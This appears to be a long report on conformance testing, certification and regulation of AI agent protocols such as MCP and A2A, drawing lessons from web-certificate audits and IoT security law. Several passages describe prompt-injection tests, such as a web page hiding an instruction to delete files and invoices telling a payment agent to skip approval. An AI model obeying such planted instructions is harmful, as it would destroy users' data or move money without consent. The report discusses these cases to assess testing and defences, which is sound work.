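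A more recent run shows how much a score depends on which tests count. *Conformance evidence*, a file supplied with one MCP software package, records a run of the official suite on 26 August 2026 against the July revision. The package passed all 37 scored scenarios and four of the 13 unscored ones, which gives 100% by the official method and 82% if every scenario counts. All nine failures concerned Tasks, a feature the package doesn't offer, so the official figure is fairer. The file describes itself as evidence, "not certification".

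According to the same file, two tests for an older revision failed in one full run because of timing, but passed when run alone. The developers changed the code and then ran the whole suite ten times without a failure. ITU warned in 1995 that a laboratory may not get identical results when it repeats a full set of tests. A single pass is therefore weaker evidence for a product that handles many requests at once.

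### A2A's test kit

A2A's agent card is a built-in counterpart to the OSI questionnaire. According to A2A, the protocol's test kit reads the card to choose which tests to run. The kit also separates mandatory from optional requirements and sorts agents into four levels. A separate testing tool, a2a-compliance, lists these levels as non-compliant, mandatory, recommended and full-featured.

A buyer could learn more from A2A's levels than from MCP's percentage. An MCP product that ignores the tested SHOULDs gets warnings but the same score as one that follows them. Under A2A's scheme, the two would get different levels, judging by the levels' names. But the agent's owner writes the agent card, and may avoid the tests for a troublesome feature by leaving it off, unless the test kit also looks for undeclared features.

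The kit runs against a live server, as the a2a elixir instructions explain, but it is mainly for SDK developers. Its published description covers version 0.3.0 of the protocol. According to A2A, its developers began rebuilding the kit for version 1.0 in March 2026. They have since added a second kit, A2A's *ITK* (2026), to check that SDKs in different versions and languages work together. This check is close to the trial runs that ITU recommended.

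Most agents in actual use might fail a conformance test. a2a-compliance cites a report from A2A's maintainers that compliance among real-world agents is "near zero", but gives no count. The developers behind a2a-compliance offer a tool for fixing the problem, so they have some interest in making the claim.

### Testing the specification itself

All these suites take the specification as given. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) also examines whether the specification requires enough. It sets out 11 principles for agent protocols, such as verifiable identity and explicit consent, and compares five protocols with them. It sorts the findings into four classes according to what the specification says.

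| Class | Position of the specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandated | MUST | MCP servers MUST sanitize tool outputs, that is, make them harmless |
| Recommended | SHOULD | MCP servers SHOULD make tokens expire |
| Hardening | Silent on one security property | A2A sets no limit on the rights an agent can pass on |
| Completeness | A whole area is missing or vague | ANP, a protocol for negotiation between agents, is unclear about how a session ends |

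The classes distinguish bugs in a product from gaps in the specification, which people often confuse. A developer whose product breaks a mandated rule has a bug to fix, but if the specification is silent, the developer has broken no rule and any complaint should go to the people who write the protocol.

To look for violations, Zheng and Zhang used model checking. They described each protocol as a set of states and permitted steps, including steps that an attacker might take. A program then explored every state that those steps could reach and tested each one against the principles. One principle is that an agent can't pass on rights it doesn't have. If C(A) is the set of rights originally given to agent A, and D(A, B) is the set that A passes on to agent B, then every reachable state must satisfy

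D(A, B) ⊆ C(A).

If A may only read a calendar and B ends up with permission to delete entries, the program reports a violation and the steps that led to it. Zheng and Zhang then turned such sequences of steps into tests for real software and ran 42 tests against SDKs and official example servers.

The model checking found 33 violations across the five protocols, which is not the same as 33 flaws in products. A2A, for example, has no rule about passing on rights, so a faithful model of A2A will reach a state that breaks the principle. The check then confirms rigorously that the rule is missing, but whether A2A should have it depends on whether one accepts the principle. The paper doesn't break the 33 down by class, so readers can't tell how many concern a MUST. 33 out of 55 (five protocols times 11 principles) is also not a reliable failure rate, because the paper mentions only seven checked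 principles for one of the protocols.

Even the mandated example is debatable. Zheng and Zhang found that MCP's reference SDK doesn't sanitize tool outputs, and treat this as non-conformance. But the MUST applies to servers, and developers can add sanitization to a server built with the SDK. The quoted rule also doesn't define a sanitized output. A sentence such as "delete the old files" may be an attack in one document and a legitimate instruction in another.

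The models were small, with two or three agents and two rights. A violation found in a small model is real within that model, but finding none would not show that a larger system is free of violations. People also had to translate the specifications into models, and they extracted 37 clauses from MCP, while Yang and colleagues counted 275. Zheng and Zhang acknowledge that this translation can introduce errors, and they use a separate label for findings that turn out to be artefacts of the model. They have withheld some results until the affected developers can respond, so outsiders can't yet check those results.

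### Consent, tool output and joined protocols

The front page of the Model Context Protocol specification states that users must "explicitly consent to and understand" all operations. A test program with access to the screen could confirm that a client displays a prompt, but not whether the user understood that "allow file access" included the folder with their tax records. To test understanding, researchers would have to show people the prompt and ask what they think will happen next. The answers would vary between users, so even a good result would depend on the users as well as the client.

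A conformance test can only partly observe how an AI model handles tool output. A tester can return a web page with a hidden instruction to delete files and watch whether the client then requests the deletion. If it does, the client has failed, but a pass tells the tester fairly little, because the model may respond differently to the same text another time. Even if the attack fails in 100 independent trials, its true success rate could be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), and an attacker can try other wordings. The result also applies only to the model and instructions tested. If the developer switches to a new model, the client's behaviour may change even though its protocol code stays the same.

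Joining two protocols can create further problems even if each half of the system passes its own tests. Suppose a company runs a bridge that passes the output of MCP tools to other agents over A2A. A malicious tool output could lead one agent to give another more rights than the user had granted. An operation that needs the user's consent in one protocol could also reach the same data through the other, which doesn't require consent.

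Zheng and Zhang modelled five such combinations and checked 21 security properties, of which 20 failed. They report that analysing one protocol at a time would have revealed none of these failures. The worst case was a chain of tool servers, in which one server forwards requests to another. All five properties they checked there failed. The figure of 20 out of 21 probably overstates the danger in practice, since a careful company can build safeguards into its bridge that the models lack. Zheng and Zhang found no security requirements for bridges in any of the protocols, so a tester could attack that company's bridge and report what happened, but could not yet test it for conformance to a security requirement.

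## What certifying bodies can vouch for

A certifier can examine things that a conformance test can't reach. For example, a certifier with access to an MCP client can check that it keeps its refresh tokens confidential by opening the file that holds them. A certificate can therefore cover more than a test report, but how much more depends on the certifier, because some examine products and others examine only the company that makes them.

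### From the laboratory to the accreditor

ISO and IEC publish separate standards for the different bodies involved.

| Body | Its standard | What it examines | What its document asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | The sample it receives | These tests gave these results on this sample |
| Product certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 | A product, process or service | The product meets the listed requirements |
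| Management-system certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | How an organisation runs its work | The organisation's system meets a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Laboratories and certifiers | This body is competent to do this kind of work |

Suppose a company sells an agent that pays invoices. A laboratory might run 400 tests on version 3.2 of the agent and report the results. A product certifier then uses this report and other evidence to decide whether to certify the agent. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the person who makes this decision must not have carried out the evaluation.

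A management-system certifier audits the company rather than the agent. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, such as assessing risks and assigning responsibility. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for the certifiers who audit against it, including what their auditors need to know about AI. The auditors might ask who can approve a new model, then look for records of the last few approvals. The company could pass and still sell an agent that pays invoices without anyone's approval, if it had assessed that risk and accepted it. For this reason, ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers from letting clients put the certification mark on a product as if the product had passed.

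The accreditor examines the certifier, partly by watching its auditors at work, and accredits it for a stated scope. A certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 has not shown an accreditor that it can judge whether an agent resists malicious instructions.

### Requirements that a certifier can verify

The ISO and IEC drafting rules allow only requirements that someone can verify, and they exclude phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. These rules bind ISO and IEC committees. ISO/IEC 17007 (first edition, *Conformity assessment*, 2009) gives guidance for standards written elsewhere, for instance by an industry consortium. It advises writing requirements as results, with limits and tolerances where these matter, and stating how to check them. Two assessors who examine the same product should then reach comparable conclusions.

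MCP's rule that servers MUST "implement proper access controls" doesn't give an assessor a limit to check against or a method for checking it. A version closer to the guidance would be "a server MUST refuse a call to any tool that the caller's token does not cover". An assessor could test this by calling each tool with a token that covers only a different tool and checking that the server refuses. The test scenarios that SEP-2484 requires could supply such methods for observable requirements. For other requirements, ISO/IEC 17007 also accepts inspection.

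Precise wording covers less than vague wording. A server that gives every caller a token for all its tools would satisfy the rewritten rule, although it arguably breaks the vague one. The protocol would need a second requirement about who may receive which token, and probably a third about who keeps that list up to date.

ISO/IEC 17007 also advises keeping requirements for the product separate from rules about who assesses it. A regulator can then cite the product requirements without adopting a particular certification scheme, and a maker, a buyer or an independent body can all use the same text. A second edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), replaced the first in February. It updates the first edition's five principles and separates requirements for the product, methods for a single activity such as testing, and rules for the assessment as a whole.

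### What a certifier can do with a SHOULD

MCP's specification for tools recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. An agent without this feature can still conform, so a certifier can ignore its absence. A buyer therefore can't tell from the certificate whether the agent allows for human approval.

The certifier can also ask for a documented reason, which the keyword itself does not require. The developer of the invoice agent might write that it works overnight, when nobody is available, and that it can pay only known suppliers and at most €50 at a time. A certifier can check that both limits exist and work. It must then judge whether they make up for the missing approval, and two certifiers might disagree.

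A certifier can instead rely on a scheme that turns the recommendation into a requirement. Companies that issue web certificates work under such a scheme, CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, which has often tightened rules in this way. For example, domain owners can record which of their accounts can obtain certificates for their names. Issuers SHOULD honour these records now and MUST do so from 15 March 2027. MCP has no such date for its planned change from SHOULD to MUST on server identifiers.

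The same scheme shows how an optional internet feature can become compulsory for one group. Since March 2026, issuers MUST check DNSSEC signatures when they look up a domain before issuing a certificate, though DNSSEC remains optional for domain owners and most don't use it. Because every issuer must now check, owners who sign their domains get some protection against forged certificates, which may make signing more attractive.

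### Four kinds of evidence for one control

If a scheme requires a named employee to approve the amount and recipient before the agent sends a payment, a certifier could gather four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the certifier does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Has the agent pay invoices in a trial system, some containing hidden instructions to skip approval | Wordings nobody tried, and differences between the trial system and the live one |
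| Document review | Reads the approval policy and the instructions to staff | Whether the agent follows the policy |
| Inspection of configuration | Checks that the live payment service rejects payments without an approval | Other routes to the money, and later changes to the setting |
| Continuous monitoring | Matches each payment in the bank's records with a recorded approval | Whether the employee read what they approved |

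The best evidence depends on where the company put the control. If the approval rule is only an instruction to the AI model, inspection can show that the instruction exists but not that the model follows it. The certifier then has to rely on tests, which can't rule out a rare failure. If the payment service itself rejects any payment without an approval, the model can't skip the step. A few tests of the service are then enough, and the certifier's time is better used to look for other routes, such as a stored card number that the agent could use on a website.

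Monitoring is the only one of the four methods that covers the months after the certifier's visit. It finds an unapproved payment only after the money has gone, so it can't replace the control, but it can reveal problems the others miss, such as an employee who approves 200 payments in ten minutes. Document review is weak evidence on its own, but the certifier needs it to know what to test, for instance whether a refund counts as a payment.

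### The rules for issuers of web certificates

Browsers accept website certificates only from issuers (certificate authorities) they trust, and an issuer that fails to check who controls a domain can let an impostor pose as a bank. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary organisation of issuers and browser makers, adopted the Baseline Requirements in November 2011, and they took effect the following July. According to their introduction, the requirements aren't mandatory for issuers "unless and until they become adopted and enforced" by the makers of browsers and similar software.

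Issuers must undergo independent audits that cover their operations without a gap, in periods of at most a year. They must normally publish each report within three months of the end of the period. The report names the auditor and the exact version of the criteria, and lists the fingerprint (a short code computed from a certificate's contents) of each issuing certificate the audit covered. Under the two main audit schemes, auditors who use European standards need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065, while those who use WebTrust, a set of criteria from the accounting profession, need a licence from WebTrust. Issuers must also check a random sample of at least 3% of their own certificates every quarter.

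An annual audit can't examine millions of certificates one by one, but a program can. In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2018) turned the Baseline Requirements and the IETF's certificate specification into 220 checks in a program called ZLint, which they ran on 240 million certificates. ZLint reports an error when a certificate breaks a MUST and a warning when it breaks a SHOULD, and it skips rules that took effect after the certificate was issued.

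| Year of issue | Certificates | Broke a MUST | Broke a SHOULD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 287,454 (12.4%) | 609,646 (26.3%) |
| 2014 | 3.6 million | 101,631 (2.9%) | 933,358 (26.2%) |
| 2016 | 50 million | 24,008 (0.04%) | 3.4 million (6.7%) |
| 2017 | 102 million | 23,207 (0.02%) | 3.4 million (3.3%) |

Much of the fall in the percentages is due to the arrival of Let's Encrypt, which had only 13 certificates with errors among its 37 million current ones. But the number of certificates that broke a MUST also fell by more than 90%, so growth in the total doesn't fully explain the fall. Over the same years, the number that broke a SHOULD rose more than fivefold.

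This may be good evidence that issuers take a MUST more seriously than a SHOULD, but about 90% of the warnings concerned a single recommended field, which 23 organisations left out, including several large ones owned by Symantec. The requirements and recommendations also differ in content, not just in keyword. The averages don't show that nearly half of the issuing organisations, most of them small, made errors in at least 10% of their certificates.

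ZLint covers 95% of the clauses in the Baseline Requirements that concern the certificate itself. It can't determine whether the issuer properly checked who controlled the domain. That check matters more than any formatting rule, because a correctly formatted certificate can still be issued to a criminal. Automated checks are also sometimes wrong. The errata to *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* remove several issuers from its lists of the worst offenders, because bugs had made ZLint report errors that weren't there.

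Since March 2025, issuers have had to run such a check on each certificate before they sign it. This prevents errors that an audit would find months later, if at all. Kumar and colleagues thought it possible but unlikely that issuers would learn to satisfy the program and neglect everything else, which would remove one of the few outward signs of a badly run issuer. However, they were writing before the check became compulsory.

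### Public logs and the removal of issuers

Outsiders can run these checks because of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Google started in 2013. Several independent organisations keep the logs, which list the certificates that issuers have created. Gasser and colleagues used them to find 907,000 certificates that broke the Baseline Requirements (*In Log We Trust*, 2018). The logs also help with the problem that ZLint can't solve, because a domain's owner can watch them for certificates in its name that it never requested.

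An issuer that learns of a certificate issued in breach of the rules MUST revoke it within five days and SHOULD do so within 24 hours. The five-day limit applies even if the fault is a harmless misplaced field. Enforcing the rule annoys the issuer's paying customers, who then have to replace their certificates at short notice.

Browser makers can stop trusting an issuer altogether. Chrome and Firefox did so with WoSign and its subsidiary StartCom, which had backdated certificates that used an outdated signature method. In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec, then one of the largest issuers.

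In June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates, and later set the start date at 12 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Update Will Block Entrust Certificates by November 2024*, Google's reasons were compliance failures over six years, unfulfilled commitments to improve and too little progress after public incident reports. Yearly audits were compulsory throughout that time but had not prevented the compliance failures.

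Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) attributed the recent incidents to a misinterpretation of the Forum's requirements, and said the company's attempt to fix them had led to further breaches unrelated to security. If that is right, the penalty seems harsh. The argument for the penalty is that formal errors are evidence of how an issuer manages the work outsiders can't see.

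The evidence for that argument is modest. Among 16 large issuing organisations, Kumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the error rate and action by browser makers, which fell to 0.58 when they grouped subsidiaries with their parent companies. Only two parent companies had lost trust, and browser makers knew about many of the errors when they acted, so the correlation is partly circular. Across all issuers, errors correlated only weakly (0.10) with failures of the issuer's revocation service, a separate measure of poor management.

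### What made those rules enforceable

The browser makers' control over access seems to have mattered most. An issuer that the main browsers reject has almost nothing to sell, but a browser can do without any one issuer. Google also limited the disruption of removing Entrust by continuing to accept certificates issued before the cut-off, so websites could switch when their old ones expired. This made removal a more credible threat than blocking every Entrust site overnight.

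Public evidence mattered too. A certificate is a small file that never changes, and anyone can test it with free software, so breaches became public even when an auditor missed them or the issuer would have preferred to stay quiet. Audits cover what the file doesn't show, such as the systems and procedures behind it.

The wording can still cause arguments after more than a decade of amendments. In *Recent incidents regarding recording Baseline Requirements version* (February 2026), Döpping and Hurst discussed a rule that issuers must record which version of the requirements they used to validate a domain. Hurst argued that "used" refers to the procedure the issuer applied, not to whichever version was current on the day. They debated this on a public mailing list, where other issuers and browser makers could read it.

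Agents lack most of these conditions. When an agent makes a payment without approval, no public log records it, and nobody outside the company could tell from the payment that approval was missing. The makers of popular AI applications could act as browser makers do and refuse MCP servers without a valid certificate, because their clients control which servers they connect to. But a certificate based on an annual visit would give them much weaker evidence than browser makers have.

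### Schemes for agents and MCP servers

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which arc42's *AIUC-1* describes as a single small company with a commercial interest. The *MCP Server Security Standard (MSSS)* (2025) is a draft standard for MCP servers. The table's AIUC-1 figures come from Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing for help with certification, and its MSSS figures come from the draft itself.

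| | AIUC-1 | MSSS draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI agents and the organisations behind them | MCP servers, but not clients or AI models |
| Mandatory and optional | 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls | Every MUST for the chosen level; a SHOULD can give way to a documented reason |
| Who assesses | Auditors | Any person or automated system |
| How long it lasts | Yearly review of operational controls, technical tests at least quarterly | Until a significant change or a new version with breaking changes; 12 months recommended |

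On these counts, two agents with the same AIUC-1 certificate could differ in dozens of controls. A buyer who cares about a particular control needs to know whether it is mandatory. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that all seven data and privacy requirements are mandatory. For an optional control, the buyer has to ask for the audit report.

AIUC-1 draws on more kinds of evidence than a management-system audit. According to the audit firm Sensiba, an auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must undergo thousands of adversarial prompts before certification. Sensiba sells these audits, so its claim that no other certification for agents is as technically grounded deserves some caution.

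Accreditation claims also need careful reading. Sensiba announced a "provisional" accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, which could mean that a national accreditation body approved it under ISO/IEC 17011 or that the company that owns the scheme did. Only the first involves an outside check on both Sensiba and the scheme owner. BSI, the British standards and certification body, audits operational controls for AIUC-1 and advertises accreditation from three bodies. That accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001, so it is relevant to auditing a company's policies and procedures but doesn't cover AIUC-1.

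The MSSS draft has no rule on accreditation and doesn't require the assessor to be independent of the developer. A developer could run a program on their own server and award the server the highest level. The draft calls the result a certification, but ISO would call it a supplier's declaration. The draft also combines requirements for servers with rules on levels and expiry, which ISO/IEC 17007 advises keeping separate. It applies to MCP "version 1.0 or later", but MCP identifies its revisions by date, so an assessor can't tell which revisions are covered.

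Other parts of the draft are more useful. It accepts source code, configuration, build files, observed behaviour and documents as evidence, and requires that the evidence match the version under assessment. If an automated check isn't enough, a human has to settle the point before the server can reach a level. However, a control can count as "not applicable" if the developer documents an alternative and someone approves it, and the draft doesn't specify who. Because clients are out of scope, even the highest level doesn't show a buyer whether an agent asks before it pays.

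Some groups offer tests without certification. In the OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event*, makers of MCP products test access control on each other's products, with results due between 7 and 9 December 2026. A participant needs only one ticked box to succeed, and can tick it if the test works with one partner. A partner that doesn't support a feature records "unable to test". The organisers will publish a table for each product, showing buyers which features worked with another maker's software. But the participants all want to succeed, and the listed steps don't include sending a server an expired token or one meant for another server. The event is therefore better evidence that the products admit authorised callers than that they refuse unauthorised ones.

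### When the model or the tools change

A certifier examines an agent as it is on one day. A week later, its AI model may be a newer version, or a server it relies on may have added a tool that issues refunds. The company running the agent may not know, because the provider of a model or remote server can change it without the company doing anything.

ISO/IEC 17065 requires certified companies to tell the certifier promptly about changes that could affect conformance, and the certifier then decides whether to repeat part of the evaluation. This works for products that rarely change, such as a kettle whose maker changes the heating element once in five years. An agent's developers may edit its instructions every day, and they would have to report each edit or decide for themselves which ones could affect conformance.

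Under the MSSS draft, a certification ends when "significant changes" occur, but the draft doesn't define the term. A new tool that can delete files is surely significant. A reworded tool description may look trivial, but it goes to the AI model and can change what the agent does. A developer who doesn't want to pay for a new assessment has a reason to call most changes minor.

Quarterly tests, as in AIUC-1, don't depend on the developer's judgement, but if the model changes the day after a test, an agent could behave differently for up to three months before the next one. Testing after every change to the model would close that gap, provided the company learns of the change. Many of the tests can run automatically, so the cost may be acceptable for an agent that handles money.

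Web certificates have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a domain can change hands after the issuer has checked who controls it. The CA/Browser Forum is responding by making certificates expire sooner. Since March 2026 a new certificate can last at most 200 days, and the limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. By then an issuer will also be able to reuse a domain check for only ten days. These short periods are practical because software can repeat the check and renew the certificate automatically. A certifier can't review an agent's code and procedures again every 47 days, but it could require the automated tests at that interval and suspend the certificate if the agent fails one.

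A certificate for an agent could also state exactly what the certifier examined, as the audit reports on issuers do with fingerprints. It could name the model version and include a fingerprint of the tool descriptions and settings. A buyer's software could then compare that fingerprint with the running agent's and warn if they differ. This check would be incomplete for a model that runs on a provider's computers, because the buyer has to trust the provider's label for the model version.

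Companies can make some controls less sensitive to change. If the payment service refuses every payment without an approval, the certifier's finding still holds after the company replaces the model, as long as nobody alters the service or gives the agent another way to pay. If the approval depends on the model following an instruction, the company needs new tests for each new model.

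## How regulation turns a recommended control into a duty

A legislator, a regulator or a large customer can make a recommended control compulsory without changing a word of the specification.

### Four routes from voluntary text to legal duty

| Route | What becomes binding | What happens to a SHOULD |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | The law's own broad requirements | It stays a recommendation, though the law may require the control anyway |
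| Incorporation by reference | The standard, or the parts the law names | It stays a recommendation unless the law adds that companies must follow it |
| Copying provisions into regulation | The regulator's version of those provisions | It becomes a duty if the regulator writes it as one |
| Purchasing condition | Whatever the contract requires | It becomes a duty for that supplier if the buyer asks for it |

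The first route is typical of EU product law. The law sets broad requirements, such as protecting personal data, and leaves the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asks one or more of the three official European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a harmonised standard. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, a product that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A maker can ignore the standard, but must then show in some other way that its product complies with the law.

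Incorporation by reference is more direct, because the law requires companies to comply with a named document. This turns the document's MUSTs into legal duties, but a company that leaves out a SHOULD still complies with the document and therefore with the law. Lawmakers who want the recommendations followed have to say so. For example, US pipeline safety rules require operators to follow the general recommendations in an American Petroleum Institute "recommended practice" on informing people who live near pipelines, unless they record why doing so is impracticable and unnecessary for safety.

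Laws usually incorporate a dated edition of a standard, because otherwise a private committee could change the law by revising its document. But the law can then fall behind the standard. If a law had made the recommendations in MCP's June 2025 revision binding, companies would have had to support Dynamic Client Registration, which the maintainers deprecated 13 months later.

Buyers can act faster than lawmakers. A bank could add one sentence to its contracts, "the server shall support authorization as described in the MCP specification", and the specification's many conditional MUSTs on authorization would then apply to every supplier that signed. Public buyers in the EU can also refer to specifications from outside the official standards bodies if the Commission has identified them as suitable. In 2014 the Commission identified several internet specifications, including DNSSEC and DKIM.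 Buyers were then allowed, but not required, to ask for DNSSEC, and its low use a decade later suggests that permission alone achieved little.

### EN 18031 and the missing password

Since 1 August 2025, internet-connected radio equipment sold in the EU, including most devices with wifi, has had to meet cybersecurity requirements under the Radio Equipment Directive. CEN and CENELEC wrote a three-part standard to support those requirements. EN 18031-1 covers network protection, EN 18031-2 covers personal data, and EN 18031-3 covers fraud in devices that handle money.

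All three parts contain clauses that let a manufacturer allow users not to set or use a password. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) cited the standards in January 2025 but attached restrictions. On passwords, the Commission reasoned that a product with this option would not properly address the risk of unauthorised access, so its conformity with the law "would not be ensured".

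| Restriction | Parts affected | Effect on the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Sections named "rationale" and "guidance" give no presumption | All three | None, because these sections only explain |
| The user may go without a password | All three | Loses the presumption |
| The product doesn't ensure parental or guardian control | Part 2, for toys and childcare equipment | Loses the presumption |
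| Criteria for secure updates are inadequate | Part 3 | Has no presumption on this point, whatever the design |

A company that makes a home camera requiring a password can apply the standard, do its own assessment, sign a declaration and start selling. If the set-up screen has a "skip" button for the password, the company loses the presumption of conformity. It also loses the right to assess its own product, because the European Commission's *Guidance on the Application of the Harmonised Standards Series EN 18031:2024* allows self-assessment only for products that the restrictions don't affect. The company must then pay for an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated for this work. When the Commission issued the guidance, 24 notified bodies were competent to assess cybersecurity under the directive.

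The restriction does not ban the skip button outright, but a manufacturer that wants to keep it has to pay a notified body to examine the product. The company could try to persuade the notified body that the camera is secure for some other reason, though the Commission's stated view would make this difficult. It might have a better argument for a lamp with little to protect.

The restriction applies if the user is *allowed* to go without a password, so it still covers a camera that ships with its password switched on if the owner can switch the password off. The IETF's 2002 policy let users disable security, but the Commission grants these devices the presumption of conformity only if users can't disable the password.

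A camera with the skip button can still conform to EN 18031, and its maker could truthfully advertise that it does. So a buyer who knows only that a product conforms can't tell whether it has the presumption.

### The UK takes three subjects from a longer standard

The UK used the third route for household devices such as cameras, speakers and connected toys. It started from EN 303 645, a general security standard for such devices from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). *Consumer IoT*, a page by Germany's federal cyber security office (BSI, not the British body with the same initials), describes the standard as voluntary for manufacturers.

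The conformance form in ETSI (2020) lists 67 provisions, 32 mandatory and 35 recommended. Thirteen of the mandatory provisions are conditional. For example, the rule against shared default passwords applies only to devices that use passwords.

In several places the ETSI standard recommends a protection in general and requires it where the potential harm is greater. Devices *should* encrypt personal data they send to the maker's online services, but *shall* encrypt sensitive personal data, such as video from a home security camera. This avoids forcing the same measure on every product. It is also more precise than MCP's recommendation to ask users before "sensitive operations", because ETSI gives examples of what counts as sensitive.

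The recommendations also have more force than a SHOULD in RFC 2119. Under provision 4-1, reproduced in StrictDoc's *ETSI EN 303 645 v2.1.1 (2020-06)*, a justification "shall be recorded" for each recommendation that a device doesn't fulfil. A manufacturer can leave out secure boot, which checks a device's software at startup, but has to write down why. An assessor can check that the explanation exists even if they disagree with it.

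*The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (UK Government, 2023) put only three of the standard's subjects into law. The rules took effect on 29 April 2024.

| Subject | What the manufacturer must do | Provisions of EN 303 645 that count as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Make each one unique to the product or let the user define it | 5.1-1 and, where relevant, 5.1-2 |
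| Reports of security problems | Publish a contact, and say when people who report a problem will hear back | 5.2-1 |
| Security updates | Publish the minimum period, with an end date, for which it will provide them | 5.3-13 |

All four provisions were already mandatory in the standard, so the UK turned none of the 35 recommendations into a duty. Its regulations also leave out the other 28 mandatory provisions, including the one on sensitive personal data. A camera that sends unencrypted video could satisfy the regulations, although it might break data protection law.

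The duties are modest. The rule on updates requires a manufacturer to publish how long it will provide them but sets no minimum, so a period of one month would satisfy it. The password rule covers any passwords a product has but doesn't require it to have one. A camera that anyone on the home network can access can therefore satisfy the UK's password rule, but in the EU its maker would lose the presumption of conformity. The UK rule also excludes API keys, which some MCP servers use to check callers. If a smart speaker had a built-in MCP server, the rule would not stop its maker from giving every speaker the same API key.

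Manufacturers have other ways to comply. They can meet the requirement on reports of security problems by following parts of an ISO/IEC standard. Under an amendment to the regulations, a current label from Japan's basic scheme for connected devices, or from any level of Singapore's, counts as compliance with all three requirements. The regulations still name the 2020 edition of EN 303 645, although ETSI (2024) has replaced it. A manufacturer that works from the new edition must check that it also meets the 2020 provisions.

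### Whether device makers comply

*Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), published by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), reports a government-commissioned survey of manufacturers from the months before the rules took effect. It found that 52% already met the password rule for all their products, 58% the rule on reporting problems and 27% the rule on update periods. Only 33 of the 394 manufacturers on the researchers' list took part, and some declined because they feared the consequences of admitting they didn't comply. The researchers also looked for public evidence on 70 companies and found that about a third met the reporting rule. The survey's figures are therefore probably too high, at least for that rule.

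Manufacturers generally found the requirements easy to implement, except for the one on update periods. They complained more about the timetable, because the rules also covered products already in warehouses and shops.

The best evidence from after April 2024 concerns only the reporting rule, because anyone can check a company's website for a policy on reporting security problems. In *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) found such policies at 199 of 491 manufacturers worldwide (41%), up from 24% in 2023 and 36% in 2024. Only 136 (28%) also said when someone who reports a problem can expect a reply, as the UK requires. The 28% isn't a UK compliance rate, since some of the manufacturers may not sell there.

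They also sampled the makers of popular devices at large retailers.

| Retailers in | Makers with a policy, 2024 | Makers with a policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| United States | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |
| EU countries | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |

The UK had the highest share in both years, and at three of its retailers every sampled maker had a policy. But the share rose by 13 percentage points in the UK, 16 in the EU and 32 in the United States, so the table doesn't show that the UK law caused the rise. The law may still have had an effect, because many companies sell the same products in all three markets and would publish one policy for all of them. The samples also changed, most obviously at Walmart, where the researchers counted 29 makers in 2024 and 15 in 2025.

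Other details suggest that the law did have some influence. Some of the new policies mention the UK act by name, and some companies put theirs in the legal section of their website. A policy adopted because of the law may not last. Tefal printed a link to its policy in its product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. Policies were also uncommon among the 68 manufacturers that Panesar and colleagues added in 2025, of which only 16 had one.

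Of 48 makers of connected devices for businesses, 44 had a policy, although the UK rules are for consumer products. Business customers may be demanding one, which would be an example of the purchasing route, but the researchers didn't examine why the makers had policies.

The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), has published little about compliance. OPSS's *Delivery Report 2025/26* mentions over 100 product assessments and checks on more than 200 manufacturers' policies. It describes the result as a clearer baseline of compliance, but its account of the regime doesn't give the share that passed. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. OPSS groups its published enforcement actions from October 2025 to March 2026 under construction products and product safety, with no heading for the security of connected devices. It may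 have persuaded companies privately, but there are few public examples of manufacturers being punished for ignoring the rules.

### The AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and NIST in December 2026

| | Where it stands | Does it cover agent protocols? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Main duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Not as a subject of the standards the Commission requested |
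| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply since September 2026, most others from December 2027 | Not as such, but it can cover products that use them |
| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | A concept paper and a request for comments | Yes, but with no binding force |

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the harmonised standards were late and the EU postponed the duties. They will now apply from December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own EU safety laws, such as toys. The Commission's request for standards covers ten subjects, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, but protocols between agents and tools are not among them.

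The AI Act can turn MCP's recommendation of human approval into a duty of human control for some companies. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively and intervene in its operation. From December 2027, an agent that rejects job applicants through an MCP tool would need some form of human control, whether the protocol says MUST, SHOULD or MAY. A person would not necessarily have to approve every call.

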